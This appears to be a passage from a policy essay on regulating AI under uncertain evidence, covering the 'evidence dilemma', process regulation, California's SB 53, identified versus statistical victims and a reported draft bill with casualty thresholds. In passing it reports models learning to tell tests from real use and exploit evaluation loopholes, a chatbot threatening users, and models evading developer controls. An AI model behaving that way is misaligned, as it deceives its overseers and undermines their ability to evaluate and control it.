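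Known harms make it easier to design a remedy. Meta's settlement removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and silences notifications at night, and each measure addresses a specific complaint. Lawmakers trying to prevent "loss of control" have no such complaints to address. But Megan's Law also addressed a specific complaint, and it probably did little about the more common kind of abuse.

### The evidence dilemma

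Legislators who wait for better evidence may find that it arrives too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy. The dilemma does not by itself justify regulation, but it does undermine the idea that waiting is neutral.

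The evidence they found is uneven. They think there is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in computer security, while the evidence on risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems could not permanently escape human control. They also reported that models had increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If that continues, the evidence available before a disaster may become less reliable as the systems become more dangerous, and legislators who wait for a clear test result may never get one.

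Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if there will be time to act on it. Suppose a safeguard would cost companies $1 billion a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real and would do $100 billion of damage. If a year's research will settle whether the danger is real, and the damage can't happen before then, it is better to wait and probably save the $1 billion. But if a real danger has an even chance of striking during that year, waiting has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, so a safeguard that works is worth buying now. Some mistakes, such as one that caused human extinction, also could not be corrected afterwards. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

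Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the 5 per cent is invented, and the example does depend on it. At 0.05 per cent, the expected cost of waiting falls to $25 million and the safeguard is a waste of money. They also doubt that anyone can predict the safeguard's effects, since limiting AI to a few companies might make some catastrophes more likely. But their own example of a speculative risk shows that investigation can be justified before any harm occurs. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the question.

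### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Harms that have already occurred are easier to measure than unprecedented ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and those successful flights helped engineers discount safety warnings. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of how it happened.

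Even a count of realised harms depends on who reports them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in. A senator who decided in early July that AI agents had done no harm would have relied on an incomplete record.

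Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because process regulation produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 as of February 2025, a government institute that studies AI safety.

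The case is strongest on that distinction. Its weakest part is the historical comparison, which sets a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 beside statements from 1965 on tobacco and 1990 on climate change, all asking for better evidence before the government acted. The resemblance is striking, but people who turn out to be right also ask for evidence, and opponents of the encryption controls could have signed much the same letter. Process rules can also be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. They accept that information gathered under these rules may lead to stricter ones later, but argue that a democracy should not be shielded from that information.

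California has tried something close to this approach. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he insisted that policy must rest on empirical evidence. He then convened a group of experts, Bommasani and colleagues, who told him that evidence includes more than observed harm. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. But they also advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other existing tools already allow. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, without endorsing any bill. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, consists mostly of such rules.

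Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with AI insiders about almost everything else, also support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they think these help whatever AI turns out to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also recommends that policymakers establish reporting that generates evidence. So the argument from evidence can justify Congress's refusal of a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence in 2024. It is a much weaker justification for leaving the whistleblower bill without a vote for about a year and a half, since the sceptics' own reasoning favours that bill. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even where the two camps agreed, and blamed the government's difficulty with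 ordinary policymaking.

### Whether an identified victim has a stronger claim

Some people would favour the identified victim even if the evidence were equally good on both sides. Suppose a mining company can spend its money either on rescuing one trapped miner or on equipment that will prevent one death next year among its other thousand miners. The expected number of lives saved is the same.

The argument for the rescue compares what each person stands to lose. The trapped man will almost certainly die without help, while each of the others faces a risk of one in a thousand. If everyone affected must be able to accept the decision, he has a far stronger complaint against choosing the equipment than any one of them has against the rescue.

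The opposing argument starts from the result of the same choice at the end of the following year, when one of the thousand miners has died. He had a name and a family all along, and his death is as bad as the trapped man's would have been. The only difference is that nobody knew in advance which miner would die. If a sealed envelope in the manager's desk had contained his name, opening it would not have made his life more valuable, so it is hard to see why the company's ignorance should have weakened his claim.

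The first argument is about concentrated risk more than names, and it is strong when someone is still trapped. It does little to justify ranking KOSA above AI safety. Selena Rodriguez and Adam Raine are dead, and no statute can rescue them. Their parents have a claim to compensation and to the truth about what happened, which courts can provide. The children whom KOSA or Adam's Law might save are statistical victims, as are the people whom a law on advanced AI might save. A choice between the bills has to depend on how many people each would protect, how badly they would otherwise suffer, and how likely the law is to work.

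### The 50-person threshold

Legislators who count statistical lives have to pick numbers, which is uncomfortable. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, for example, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or severely injured or more than $1 billion of damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the danger would have to be "foreseeable and imminent" and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could stop the model.

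Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and complained that it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. The draft's triggers of 50 deaths and $1 billion are separate, with no rate of exchange between them, though dividing one by the other gives $20 million a person. American regulators already put a dollar value on a statistical life when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the debate that Schelling joined in 1968 was about how to do so. A law that let the government halt any model that might contribute to a single death would also stop models that save lives. Some threshold is therefore unavoidable, but it is fair to object that a company the law would regulate chose this one.

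The number of deaths also matters less than the conditions attached to it. A danger certain to kill 40 people would not qualify, while a small chance of killing thousands might, depending on how a judge read "foreseeable and imminent". The chatbot deaths would not count, however many there were, because none of the three listed causes covers them, though the families could presumably still sue. The draft therefore gives no weight to the kind of identified victim who has moved legislators most.

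The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company asked for governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic maintains that the October draft represents the same proposals, but "imminent" is a much stricter word than "significant". The word also conflicts with the point about irreversible harm. Morris's program reached thousands of machines within a day, while the draft would give an evaluator three days to report a danger. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to ten would not fix that. Removing "imminent" might, but a judge would then have to rule on the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor believe nobody can make reliably.
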